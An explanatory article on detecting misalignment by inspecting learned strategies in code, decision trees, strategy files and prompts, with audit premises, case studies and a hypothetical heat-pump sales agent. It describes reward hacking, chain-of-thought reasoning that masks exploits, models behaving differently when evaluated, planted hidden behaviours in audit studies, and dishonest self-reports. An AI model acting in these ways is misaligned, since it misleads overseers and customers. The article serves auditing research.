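# Inspecting learned strategies to detect misalignment in AI systems

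## Learned strategies and the argument for reading them

Inspecting learned strategies is a proposed way to find misalignment in an AI system before it is deployed. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. This can happen by accident, because developers do not write most of what a modern AI system does. They set up a training process that rewards some results over others, and the system acquires behaviors that earn reward. A learned strategy is a regular way of acting that a system picked up through training or experience and that nobody wrote for it. Many learned strategies are what the developers hoped for, but some raise the training score without serving the purpose behind it, or while working against it.

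Researchers are exploring several ways to read the strategies that AI systems learn. A system can learn in text or program code from the start, so people can read whatever it has learned. Researchers can also try to translate the numbers inside a trained network into words. The option that takes the least work is to ask the model how it behaves. These approaches rest on assumptions that are much harder to check than to state, and that make little sense without some idea of what training produces.

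### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them) learns by trial and error. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

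Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds it settles on a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The designers supplied only the reward, not this rule.

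In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π picks action a in situation s. Training looks for the π that gives the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The thermostat's policy fits on one line, but a neural network's policy is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Learning consists of changing those numbers. A common method, the policy gradient, estimates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the expected reward, and shifts the weight accordingly. It then repeats the process with new attempts at the task. No step in this process produces a description of the strategy that the new weights implement.

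Language models learn their policies in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text makes a model good at continuing text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Fine-tuning trains such a model further. In instruction fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the weights so that the model predicts those answers piece by piece.

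In RL on a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. The model writes a response and receives a score for it, and training shifts the weights towards responses that score well. The score may come from checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so the finished policy mixes what RL taught with a good deal that was there before.

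### When the score and the purpose come apart

Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training a proxy at best. Developers want helpful answers, but they can only compute a number that usually goes up when answers are helpful. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes the true reward, R, which captures what developers want but which developers often cannot compute, from the proxy, R̂, which training uses. Reward hacking occurs when a policy achieves a high R̂ by exploiting loopholes but does poorly on R. For instance, if the model that scores answers has learned to give long ones higher scores, a policy can increase its reward by padding its answers.

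Specification gaming, a broader category than reward hacking, occurs when a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for cases where the exploit targets the reward or the measurement itself. Misalignment is broader than both, since a system could pursue something its developers never wanted even if nobody could find a flaw in the scoring.

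Many current models write out text, called the chain of thought, while they work towards an answer. It is an obvious place to look for reward hacking, and sometimes it contains the exploit in plain words. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* calls this explicit hacking. In implicit hacking, the chain of thought presents plausible but made-up reasoning that masks the exploit. Even a truthful chain of thought covers only the task at hand, so someone who reads many of them still hasn't read the model's policy.

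### Why nobody can simply read the weights

The policy is in the weights, and the developer has access to all of them. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years, and the reader would learn nothing, because a weight has meaning only in combination with the others.

Inspecting the network's neurons, one level up, helps less than one might hope, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes such neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, so that some neurons serve several features. This can work because most features are inactive on most inputs, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other. *Understanding AI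 from the Inside* (2026) cautions that neurons with mixed meanings do not by themselves prove that superposition is the cause. Whatever the cause, an inspector can't expect to find a single neuron that stands for a strategy such as "flatter the customer".

Tools for separating overlapping features exist, but applying them to the largest models takes enormous computing power. Even the basic question of how to divide a network into meaningful parts remains open, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Translating weights into text is therefore a research programme with both successes and failures, not a routine procedure.

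### Places to store a strategy

A system can store what it has learned outside its weights. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes policies that consist of ordinary program code. An AI coding agent reads the record of failures, edits the code and runs it again, without changing any network weights. In one such policy, for the video game Breakout, the agent wrote a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when the ball has been bouncing for a long time without scoring.

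A strategy can also be stored in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. Biddulph and Carroll improve a model's score by updating these instructions instead of its weights, an example of what they call legible learning. An agent can also store strategies in its own files, such as a memory file, which holds notes from earlier tasks, or a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of task. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sharing one file of notes while working on the same job.

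A learned strategy in text or code that a person can read, change and keep in versions is a written strategy, and the model that carries it out is the executor. The definition bundles together three properties that can come apart:

- A strategy is readable if a competent person can understand it in the form in which the system stores it.
- It is editable if a person can change one part and leave the rest as it was.
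- It is versioned if earlier states remain available, along with a record of which state ran when.

Model weights are not readable, but they are versioned, because developers routinely save copies called checkpoints. Code can be readable and still be hard to edit. Weng imagines an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other line, so even someone who can follow a given line can't safely change it. A memory file that an agent overwrites after each task is readable and editable, but its earlier contents are lost unless somebody saves the old copies.

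| Place | Readable | Editable | Versioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | By further training, with side effects that are hard to predict | Yes, if the developer saves checkpoints |
| Program code | Usually | Yes, if its parts are reasonably separate | Yes, under ordinary version control |
| System prompt | Usually | Yes | If the developer keeps old copies |
| Memory or skill file | Usually | Yes, often by the agent as well as by people | Only if something saves each state |

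### The argument for inspection

An auditor is the person or program that reads a strategy file. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, define alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, to mean outside assessment of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims with access to non-public information. Reading a strategy file is an audit in the narrower sense and could be one step of an audit in the broader sense.

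An auditor can miss a misaligned system, or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound system or a harmless strategy. Flagging more reduces misses but increases false alarms. An auditor who flags every odd sentence will miss little, but people will soon stop paying attention to the flags.

The case for reading a written strategy before deployment has four premises:

1. Completeness: everything safety-relevant that the system learned is in the text that the auditor reads.
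2. Faithfulness: the system acts as a competent reader of the text would expect.
3. Stability: the version that the auditor reads is the version that runs.
4. Recognition: the auditor can tell from the text that a strategy is misaligned.

Suppose a system has learned a misaligned strategy and the four premises hold. The text then contains the strategy (completeness), and a reader can correctly predict from the text what the system will do (faithfulness). This remains true of the system that customers or colleagues will use (stability). An auditor who reads the text will also recognize that the strategy is misaligned (recognition). Reading the text before deployment therefore detects the misalignment. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one premise.

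All four premises must also hold at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding in a given case, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. This matters most when an auditor finds nothing wrong in a text, because that result is worth something only if the text is complete. An auditor who finds a harmful instruction relies on fewer premises. The auditor still needs to know that the system follows the instruction and that the same version will run, but the text doesn't have to be complete.

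Asking the model changes what the auditor reads. In place of a text that the system uses, there is a self-report, the model's own statement of how it behaves or why. The four premises still apply to it. A self-report can leave things out, fail to match the behaviour, go out of date, or describe a bad strategy in words that sound fine. Two further conditions come in because the model has to produce the report:

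5. Access: the model has information about its own strategy to report.
6. Honesty: the model reports what it knows about its strategy.

A strategy file can be read even if neither condition holds, because the text is in the file whether or not any model could have produced it when asked.

### An invented example: the sales agent

A hypothetical company sells heat pumps through an AI agent, which chats with customers online and decides whom to follow up with and how hard to press them. Each week a language model uses the sales records to revise a strategy file, which the agent reads at the start of every conversation. A revision's score is the value of the contracts customers sign the following week. After two months the file has forty lines. Most of them concern reply times and the layout of quotes, but one is "Favour customers who never seek a second opinion."

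Such a line could raise the score because a customer who gets a second opinion may learn that a smaller unit would do, or that the price is high. The company wanted to sell suitable heat pumps to people who needed them, but its score counts signatures. Real training can have a similar effect. In the experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), RL that rewarded only success at persuasion substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether or not the means were acceptable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people, who often get better at manipulating others when their job is sales or negotiation.

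If every premise holds, an auditor reads the forty lines in a few minutes, finds this one and deletes it. But the line might never have been written to the file. Suppose the executor's earlier training left it with a habit of pressing harder on people who sound trusting. The habit brings in sales from the first week, so there is no reason to add it during the weekly revision, and the file contains only thirty-nine harmless lines. The auditor then passes the system, which is a miss caused by the failure of completeness.

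A failure of faithfulness can produce either kind of error. The executor may be so firmly disposed to treat customers alike that the line about second opinions has no effect, and the auditor then raises an alarm over something no customer will experience. Or the file may contain the instruction "Recommend the smallest unit that will heat the house", while the executor, in long conversations, drifts towards recommending the large units in the file's sample quotes. An auditor who reads the instruction then expects cautious advice that customers in those conversations don't get.

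Whether an auditor recognizes a problematic strategy depends heavily on its wording. An auditor could miss "Give priority to customers with high decision confidence", even though it might pick out the same people. Even the original line has an innocent interpretation, since customers who collect several quotes take longer to sign and the agent may have limited time for follow-up. To see the problem, the auditor has to know what a second opinion tends to reveal in this trade. An auditor who knows too little may also flag a harmless courtesy, such as "Stop contacting customers who have signed elsewhere".

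Stability fails if the auditor correctly approves the file on Monday and the weekly revision adds the line on Friday, because the approved version is no longer in use.

Suppose instead that the company trained the agent's weights directly and there is no file. The auditor asks the agent how it chooses which customers to pursue, and it answers that it looks at their heating needs and budget. The model may be unable to draw on its learned preference for customers who are trusting when it answers questions, so it gives a reasonable guess based on what sales agents generally do. That would be a failure of access. It would be a failure of honesty if the model had the information but gave a reassuring answer because earlier training rewarded such answers. The reply could be identical in both cases, so the auditor could not tell from it alone which condition had failed, or whether either had.

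### How inspection differs from behavioural testing

The usual alternative is to put the system into many situations and watch what it does. Behavioural testing has the advantage of observing behaviour directly. It does not matter to a tester whether the sales agent's habit comes from the file or from the weights, so completeness and faithfulness are not concerns. However, testing only shows how the system behaves in the situations that somebody tried.

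This matters more when the situation that reveals the misbehavior is rare. Suppose the sales agent misbehaves only when a customer mentions having nobody to check the quote with, and one test conversation in a thousand includes such a remark. After a thousand independent test conversations, there is still a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the remark has never come up. Five thousand conversations would bring that chance below 1%. But if the people who wrote the test scripts never thought to include such a remark, running more tests from the same scripts will not help. A single line in a strategy file, by contrast, covers every customer it applies to, including those nobody thought to simulate.

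Sheshadri and colleagues also found that results depended on the choice of situations. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted to test whether auditors could find them. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour, either by chatting with the model alone or by also reading transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that turns short scenario descriptions into long test conversations. The transcripts covered 106 standard scenarios. With them, the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the number fell from 60 of 64 runs with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the standard scenarios are fairly narrow and largely involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Because researchers deliberately altered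 these models, the exact rates may not carry over to misalignment that arises by itself, but there is little reason to think that the choice of scenarios would matter less there.

Newer systems create further difficulties for testing. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international assessment of AI risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that testers can run a present-day model through thousands of scenarios, but would struggle to reproduce the months of connected experience that an agent with a long memory accumulates on the job. If that experience is stored in a readable file, an auditor can at least look at it.

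The two methods also work well together. An auditor who reads the line about second opinions, and is unsure whether the executor acts on it, can write a test they would probably not have thought of otherwise. In the test, two groups of simulated customers ask for the same heat pump for the same house, but customers in one group mention that a sister who installs heating systems will look over the quote. The auditor then compares the prices the two groups are quoted.

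## Strategies learned as program code

Program code is close to the best case for inspection because the computer runs exactly the text that the auditor reads. A careful reader can therefore work out, in principle, what the system will do in any situation. Researchers mainly produce such policies by training a neural network and then building a program that imitates it, or by having a language model write a program and revise it after each trial.

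### Programs that imitate a network

The classic imitation method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It produces a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an action. A thermostat needs only one question ("Is it below 70°F?"), but most tasks need many more. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, reuse VIPER's procedure, which works roughly as follows:

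1. Train a network by RL. The network will serve as the teacher.
2. Let the network act, record each situation together with the action it chose, and fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree act. Its mistakes will lead it into situations that the network rarely met. Record those too, along with what the network would have done in each.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat.
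5. Keep the tree that earns the most reward.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a bad action would greatly reduce the reward, so that training prioritizes the tree's accuracy in those situations.

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of situations in which the program acts as the network does:

fidelity = (situations where both choose the same action) / (all situations tested)

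A tree can have high fidelity to a network and still lack the behavior an auditor is looking for. Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot, and researchers compare it with two trees in 10,000 situations. In 20 of them, a person is half hidden behind boxes and the network keeps the robot moving. The first tree stops the robot in those 20 situations and matches the network in all the others, so its fidelity is 99.8%. The second tree keeps the robot moving in all 20 but takes a different route around empty shelves in 300 harmless situations, so its fidelity is 97%. An auditor who chose by fidelity would pick the first tree, which doesn't show the network's dangerous behavior.

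This matters if the company installs the network in the robot and uses the first tree only as a description, because the auditor will then approve a robot that drives at people. If the company installs the tree instead, the robot no longer has the habit. VIPER's weighting does not solve the problem, because it is based on how much training reward a mistake loses. If the reward ignored near misses, the 20 situations get no extra weight.

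### What the Pong agent had learned to watch

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong using strategies that people could inspect. The agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and compute simple relations from it, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the VIPER algorithm then turns the network into a decision tree.

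The researchers traced one of the tree's decisions and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to watch.

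To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary networks trained on pixels. Importance maps, a common diagnostic that highlights the parts of the screen that influence a decision, had revealed no problem in those networks. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles but could not show how the network used each of them.

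Removing the opponent from the list of objects corrected this. Agents trained this way could play with or without a visible opponent. In the standard game, they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that could still see the opponent, so the shortcut had brought no real advantage.

Inspection clearly succeeded here. In the ordinary game, an agent that watches the paddle behaves almost identically to one that watches the ball. More test matches would not have distinguished them, but reading the tree suggested a test that did. However, the problem was easy to recognize because everyone knows what a Pong player should watch.

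### Fixing a strategy by editing it

Kohler and colleagues took the same problem further. Their method also imitates a network with a tree, but limits the tree's size and converts it into a Python program of if-else statements. Its tests can compare two quantities, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle. In their Pong program, one test in six used the opponent's vertical position, `Enemy.y`. They replaced it with `Ball.y` in the code, without retraining. The edited program played the standard game as well as before and no longer did worse in a version where the opponent stops moving after each return.

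A second edit corrected behavior learned from a flawed reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the agent earns its reward by destroying enemies. Both the network and the program that imitated it collected divers but left them under water. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program, `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`, which sends the submarine to the surface once it has a diver on board. The share of games in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

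The Seaquest case is harder for an auditor than the Pong case because the fault is a missing rule rather than a suspicious variable. An auditor who looks for bad lines in the Seaquest program will find none. To see the problem, the auditor has to know the goal of the game and notice that nothing in the program serves it.

### Programs written by a language model

The second route works without a network to imitate. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tried it on the hot rolling of steel, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, a controller must choose how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The finished steel should have the right thickness, temperature and grain size, and the mill has limits on force and torque.

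The researchers had a language model, in most runs Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write controllers for a simulated mill. In each round the model proposed three strategies in words, picked one, wrote it as a Python function, and received a detailed breakdown of the function's scores in eight scenarios. Over 52 runs and 730 rounds, the best controller scored 55.5 on average. A deliberately simple controller the researchers wrote by hand scored 41.0. They did not compare either controller with a neural network.

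The best controller has three layers, and each makes sense to someone who knows the process:

- **Thickness:** If one pass can remove everything that remains, the controller does that. Otherwise it presses harder while the steel's grains are still coarse.
- **Waiting time:** The further the steel is above its target temperature, the longer the controller lets it cool, up to 40 seconds.
- **Speed:** The controller slows the rollers when the force passes 70% of the limit and speeds them up when the force is low.

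The first layer also contains a branch labelled "conservative", which splits the last reduction into two gentler passes. This branch never runs, because an earlier line handles every case that could reach it. An auditor reading quickly could conclude that the controller behaves more cautiously than it does, even though the code specifies its behavior exactly.

Reading every controller this carefully was impractical because a single run produces dozens of candidates, and each can receive an almost unlimited number of input combinations. Siboni and colleagues therefore built an automated audit. It scans the code for forbidden operations and missing safeguards, calculates each output's possible range, and then checks eleven requirements drawn from the physics of rolling. Where possible, the theorem prover Z3 proves that a requirement holds for every valid input. The audit tests the remaining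 requirements on 207 sample inputs. It usually takes about a twentieth of a second per controller.

The audit covered 174 controllers and proved that none of them ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the mill's limit on thickness reduction per pass, or requests a negative reduction. It found no serious errors. It also showed that the search had often failed to produce controllers that adjust the rolling speed. On the test inputs, 92 of the 174 never changed the speed in response to force or temperature.

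Yet the best controller, which had passed the audit, got stuck in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search. In one of them, the slab had to go from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the controller needed to remove 3.400015 mm but was allowed to remove only 3.4 mm, so it did not meet the condition for the final pass and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, and the controller repeated the request until time ran out. None of the eleven requirements covered whether the controller makes progress. One extra line requiring this would have caught the fault, but someone would have had to think of including it.

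The same gap appears with ordinary force and torque limits. The audit's requirements cover the actions that a controller requests, but not the forces that result. Over 81 standard test cases, the best controller broke these limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. Automation shifts the job of recognising failures to the people who write the requirements, and they can overlook a kind of failure just as the author of a behavioural test can.

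The audit tool also had bugs. One made the prover use outdated values, which led to invalid proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab always receives at least as large a reduction. These included the best controller, which requests a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed this bug and four others after running the tool on the whole collection.

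### Six properties that come apart

Researchers can extract a list of separate rules from a network instead of a complete program. Each rule specifies the action the network takes in a certain kind of situation. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) argues that calling such a system "auditable" mixes up six different claims, and tests each one separately. The experiments use two small control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the best score is 500, and swinging up a two-link arm, where the worst score is −500.

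Liu trained eight networks on each task and divided every measurement, such as the pole's angle, into four bands. Liu added a rule to a network's list if the network took the same action at least eight times, and at least 70% of the time, in situations with the same combination of bands.

| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Does the stored log match what ran? | Yes. Every recorded step replayed exactly, and the check rejected a copy with one altered reward |
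| Lossless coding | Does decompressing the log restore it exactly? | Yes, though the files were 8–10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | In what share of new steps does some rule apply? | 98.3% (cart) and 95.7% (arm), with all eight lists merged |
| Behavioural agreement | How often do two networks choose the same action in new situations? | 51.4% (cart), about what chance would give |
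| Composition quality | How well does a policy that merges the rules perform, and how often do its rules conflict? | 206 points with few conflicts (cart); −443 with conflicts in 89% of decisions (arm) |
| Value-model reliability | Are estimates of future reward good enough to choose between the networks' actions? | No. A policy that relied on them scored 9 (cart) and −499.6 (arm) |

The most surprising result is for behavioural agreement. The two networks compared had similar rule lists. Of the rules that appeared in either list, 58% appeared in both, and the lists never contradicted each other in the 77 kinds of situation that both covered. But when Liu compared the networks themselves in 10,000 new situations, they agreed barely more often than two coin flips would.

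Two explanations seem plausible. Four bands per measurement are coarse, so one rule can cover many situations that the networks treat differently. The networks also tend to reach different situations. In the situations one network typically reached, the other pushed the cart in the same direction 4,994 times out of 5,000. Whatever the cause, an auditor should not approve a new system because its rules resemble those of a system that has already passed.

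Liu had taken the rules from training, when the networks choose their actions with some randomness. In use, each network always takes the action it rates most probable. Rebuilding the rules from those actions raised the merged policy's score on the arm task from −443 to −142, but slightly lowered its score on the cart task. A rule list may therefore describe how a network behaved in training better than how it behaves in use. These figures show that one kind of success does not guarantee another, but they come from two small tasks and a single way of dividing up situations, so they may not carry over to larger systems.

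### Using rules to find weaknesses

A partial list of rules can still help an auditor find faults. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents a method called LEGIBLE, which extracts rules from a network's recorded decisions, including rules about actions the network avoids. In the maze game Pac-Man, one such rule is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". People then supply symmetries of the game, which turn this rule into matching rules for south, east and west. Finally, the method forces the network to obey all the rules and compares its score with and without them. If the score rises with the rules, the network had probably learned the original rule for only some directions.

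Tappler and colleagues tried this on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the task, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness. The lowest figure may mean little, because the statistical test's 5% threshold lets some chance improvements through. Randomly generated rules did better in three of the driving tasks and mostly worse elsewhere. Enforcing the useful rules together also improved play. On the largest Pac-Man level with power capsules, the average score rose from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas doubling the training time did not improve it.

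The method has a serious limitation for detecting misalignment, because it counts something as a weakness only if correcting it raises the reward. A rule that stopped an agent from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, would lower the reward, so the method would discount that rule. It also discards rules that apply in fewer than 1% of situations, so it would miss a harmful action that occurs that rarely. An auditor could still read the extracted rules directly, but the list would be incomplete.

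### How large a program can people understand?

None of these studies measured how an auditor's success changes as programs grow, so any limit on program size is a matter of judgement. The clearest successes involve small programs. Kohler and colleagues worked with trees of 16 to 64 nodes, where each node is either a question or a final action. A 64-node tree has about 32 final actions, each with its own chain of conditions, and a patient reader can go through them all. They also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. The practitioners gave these programs the highest ratings for how well they could follow the policy and check its reasons. But Pong is a simple game, and the study did not test whether the practitioners could find a hidden fault.

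An auditor can still explain a single decision made by a larger tree, because a balanced tree with 1,000 final actions reaches each one after only about ten questions. But checking the tree before deployment means going through all 1,000 actions. Kohler and colleagues similarly criticize VIPER because its trees can grow too large for people to work through.

Even a small program can be hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which is to give three doses at set times after planting. The program reproduces the expert's decisions perfectly with only five conditions, but one of them is whether the nitrogen level minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. That is easy to calculate, but few readers would see from it what the expert had in mind.

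Readable code also depends on readable inputs. People can understand a rule about `Ball.y` but not one about the brightness of pixel 4,071. Both Kohler's and Delfosse's teams used a tool that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory and would need a neural network to recognize objects, so part of its policy would be unreadable. The list of objects may also omit something important, such as the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, in which case no program built on the list can learn to come up for air.

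### What readability costs in performance

On simple tasks, inspectable strategies can perform about as well as neural networks. Kohler and colleagues' programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, and some programs with only 16 nodes also matched or beat them. Delfosse and colleagues' inspectable agents did at least as well as ordinary networks in all nine games they tried. However, the networks were sometimes weak baselines. In Seaquest, the inspectable agents averaged 2,411 points and the networks 837, while human players score about 20,000.

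Programs fall further behind neural networks in performance on harder tasks. Kohler and colleagues' programs matched the networks on two simulated robots but could not control two others, Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance. In Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, worked better than one 64-node program, so some of the performance gap may come from how researchers organize the code.

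Liu's results on the cart task support the same conclusion. The policy that merged eight rule lists scored 206, while the eight networks averaged 331 and four of them reached the maximum of 500. When Liu forced networks to follow their own extracted rules during training, the average score fell from 327 to 272, although three of the eight networks improved.

### Building AI as plain code

A more radical proposal is to do without trained weights altogether. Developers would build an AI system as ordinary code, and it would improve only through edits that someone reviews before they take effect, as software teams already do for their products. Weng's Breakout player and the steel controllers are small examples of policies that improve through edits, though a language model made the edits and no person approved each one. If the whole system were built this way, completeness would hold by design,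 because every learned strategy would be in the code. Each edit would also leave a record of what changed and when.

A system that learns its strategies as program code might never be capable enough to compete with trained networks. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognizing images and understanding language, but trained networks eventually outperformed those rules. Much of what a network learns about telling a cat from a dog may have no short description in code. A company that accepted a much weaker system because it was readable would probably lose customers to one that did not.

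That history is weaker evidence than it used to be, because language models can now write and test code far faster than those programmers could. But if a system needs millions of lines to match a network, and a language model rewrites thousands of them a day, people cannot review the edits carefully. They would have to rely on automated audits, which miss whatever their designers did not think to specify. The code might also call a trained network for the difficult parts, and those parts of the strategy would then still be in weights that people cannot read.

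For now, plain code looks most promising for narrow tasks with a few meaningful inputs, such as running a rolling mill. It is much less suitable for customer service agents, because nobody knows how to write tact or good judgement as if-statements. Developers of such agents more often write the strategy as instructions in ordinary language and have a language model interpret them.

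## Strategies learned as plain-language instructions

Developers can write plain-language instructions by hand, or an algorithm can search for them by trying many versions and keeping those that work best. Everything the algorithm learns is in the text of the instructions, but the behavior of the model following them also depends on its own training.

### Searching for a text that people can use

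Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a search of this kind called "learning the prior". A prior is how plausible someone finds an idea before seeing the evidence. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought neural networks start from the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture what people believe. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

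Her example is a model that learns to recognize dog breeds from labelled photos. Every husky in these photos stands on snow, but some huskies the model must classify later stand on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled photos, and so does "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white". A network may well learn the snow rule, even though a person would find the wolf rule far more plausible.

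Imitative generalization therefore searches for a text, z, that gives instructions for labelling photos. It picks the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

- P(z) is the probability that a person gives to the instructions before seeing the labelled photos.
- xᵢ is a photo and yᵢ is its correct label.
- P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who relies on z would give to the correct label.
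- Σ adds up the results for all the labelled photos.

By Bayes' rule, the highest-scoring z is the one a consistent reasoner with that prior would find most probable after seeing all the photos. People then use that text to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Since people can't judge every candidate text, two more models learn to predict their plausibility judgements and their labels.

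Suppose a person finds the wolf rule a thousand times as plausible as the snow rule. The wolf rule then starts with a lead of log 1,000, or about 6.9, and keeps it if both rules predict the labels equally well. But if people using the snow rule assigned 99% probability to the correct label on each photo, and people using the wolf rule assigned 95%, the snow rule would gain about 0.04 per photo and take the lead after 168 photos. A sensible prior can decide between rules that predict about equally well, but it can't outweigh a large amount of data that favours a bad rule.

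The score depends on predictions that people make using the text, so a text that merely sounds good will score badly. This is an advantage over asking a model for both a prediction and an explanation, where nothing forces the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction.

Barnes describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is difficult, and a text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long. People might need help from other AI systems to use it. Filan (2021) interviewed Barnes about combining the idea with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. People are also poor at assigning probabilities to long collections of claims that affect one another, although they may only need to judge whether a change makes a text more or less plausible.

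### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Prompt optimization is a practical method similar to this idea. It also searches for a text, but a language model, rather than a person, follows the text. The score usually has no term for plausibility, so it doesn't penalize strange or sinister instructions that raise the reward.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a widely used prompt optimizer. The executor's weights stay fixed throughout, and only its prompt changes:

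1. Start a pool with one simple prompt, and set some tasks aside for comparing prompts.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool and run the executor with it on a few other tasks. Each attempt is called a rollout.
3. Score each rollout with the reward function. Keep the executor's reasoning and output, along with any text that explains the score, such as an error message.
4. Show all of this to a language model, the optimizer, which works out what went well or badly and rewrites the prompt.
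5. Run the executor with the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, add the new prompt to the pool and test it on the tasks set aside.
6. Repeat until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the tasks set aside.

In step 2, GEPA finds the prompts that achieve the top score on at least one of the tasks set aside, removes any that another prompt beats overall, and picks among the rest at random, favoring prompts that lead on more tasks. If one prompt leads on seven of ten tasks and another on the other three, GEPA picks the first 70% of the time. In a comparison on four benchmarks, this method improved the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the best prompt so far improved it by 6.1. The method also allows a trick that works with only a few users to stay in the pool long enough for the optimizer to develop it.

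Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of RL, on six benchmarks using the small model Qwen3 8B. The model averaged 45.2 points at the start, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average. GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38 points to GEPA's 32.

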